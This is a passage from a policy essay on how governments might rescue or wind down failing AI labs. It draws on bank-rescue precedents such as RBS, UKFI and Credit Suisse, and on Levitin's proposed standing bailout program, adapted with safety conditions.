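Living wills have a mixed record in real crises. Ramzanali told The Capitol Forum that Silicon Valley Bank had never been on anybody's list of banks too big to fail. Swiss officials had a plan for winding up Credit Suisse, but when the bank ran into trouble in March 2023, they instead arranged a sale to UBS with state guarantees. Splitting up a company can also be much harder than its managers expect. In 2009, the European Commission made Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) promise to sell about 300 branches. RBS spent roughly £1.8 billion trying to separate them, and in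 2017 the Commission accepted a package of help for rival banks instead.

Officials should make a lab rehearse a handover. They could ask it to move one model to another company's computers and have a different team run it, then measure how long customers went without service. A lab might pass with its smallest model and still fail with its largest, so officials should choose which model it moves.

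### Britain's arm's-length shareholder

A rescue agreement that included shares would also have to settle who in government holds them. After the 2008 crisis Britain owned most of RBS and more than 40% of Lloyds. In November 2008 it put UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a Treasury-owned company, in charge of both stakes. UKFI had to leave daily decisions to the banks and protect the value of the shares for taxpayers, while considering financial stability and competition.

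This only sometimes kept ministers at a distance. The Treasury itself negotiated lending targets with the banks. In January 2012 the chief executive of RBS, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of almost £1 million after the opposition threatened a vote in Parliament. Hester left the following year amid reports of pressure from the Treasury. A parliamentary commission concluded that the arm's-length arrangement disguised direct government control and recommended closing UKFI.

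Regulators did fine RBS, the state's bank, £87.5 million in 2013 for helping to manipulate interest rates and £56 million in 2014 for a computer failure that locked customers out of their accounts. RBS also cut bankers' bonuses to cover much larger American fines for the interest-rate case, which is one way to make a fine affect staff when taxpayers own most of the company.

UKFI only partly solves the conflict between owning and regulating, because the officials who manage the shares are separate from those who write the safety rules, but both answer to the same government. Its mandate would also be a poor fit for an AI lab, since a body that must protect the value of its shares has reason to favor early releases. A better mandate would forbid the shareholding body from opposing safety decisions. The Commerce Department, which agreed to the Intel deal and runs CAISI, should not hold the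 shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) holds that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates, and the department would fail that standard if it tested a lab while holding its shares.

### A rescue program with terms set in advance

Levitin and colleagues propose that Congress pass rescue terms in advance so that they aren't written in a panic. Levitin describes the approach in *No More Bailouts* (Credit Slips, 2020) as "in case of emergency, break glass." Congress would create a standing program and vote to activate it during a national economic emergency. A large company could then choose between private financing, ordinary Chapter 11 and the program.

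A company that chose the program would go through a special bankruptcy that cancelled its existing shares and converted some of its bonds into new ones. For every dollar of bonds converted, the Federal Reserve would invest a dollar in return for preferred shares. If the company needed more money, the Fed would lend it and be repaid before every other lender.

Suppose a lab needs $20 billion of help and has only $4 billion of bonds. Converting them counts as $4 billion of help, the Fed's matching investment provides another $4 billion, and a loan covers the remaining $12 billion. The lab receives $16 billion in cash, three-quarters of it as new debt.

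The company could not pay ordinary dividends, buy back its shares or spend money on politics while the Fed was invested. The Fed could veto major transactions and attend board meetings, and could get board seats if the company missed its targets. An inspector general, an outside panel and a committee of Congress would oversee the program. The suggested terms protect jobs and pay but do not cover dangerous products, so Congress would have to add safety conditions for AI.

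The program would also protect directors from lawsuits if they sought help in good faith, while those who delayed and deepened the company's insolvency could be personally liable. A failing lab's board would then have less reason to bet everything on one rushed release.

Other parts of the program fit a lab badly. Levitin and colleagues protect suppliers because suppliers often lack the power to charge a shaky customer more, and because they are employers themselves. That reasoning suits a small parts maker, but the biggest suppliers to OpenAI and Anthropic are among the richest companies in the world. Some also own shares in the labs, and they would lose those shares but still collect on every computing contract. The program also limits its loans to 75% of what the company's assets were worth before the crisis, so a lab whose assets had fallen from $100 billion to $30 billion could still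 borrow up to $75 billion.

Critics can object that a standing program would make rescues more expected and so encourage the risks that lead to them. Levitin and colleagues reply that their proposal is a "no bailout" law, since shareholders lose everything and bondholders must share the loss. This reply is stronger for shareholders than for lenders. In the earlier data center example, lenders faced a 5% yearly chance of losing $60 on every $100, or $3 a year on average. If the program turned each $100 of debt into shares worth $60, they would lose $40 in a default, or $2 a year on average. Lenders could then charge about one percentage point less interest than if they expected no help, compared with three points less if they expected a full bailout.

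Congress could also ignore the terms in a crisis and pay everyone in full. Levitin and colleagues accept this but argue that a published standard would force legislators to explain why they were being more generous. Alternatively, Congress could enact the conditions without the program, requiring any future rescue of a lab to include them but promising no money. Lenders would then have less reason to expect help, and officials would still have a set of terms ready when they needed one.
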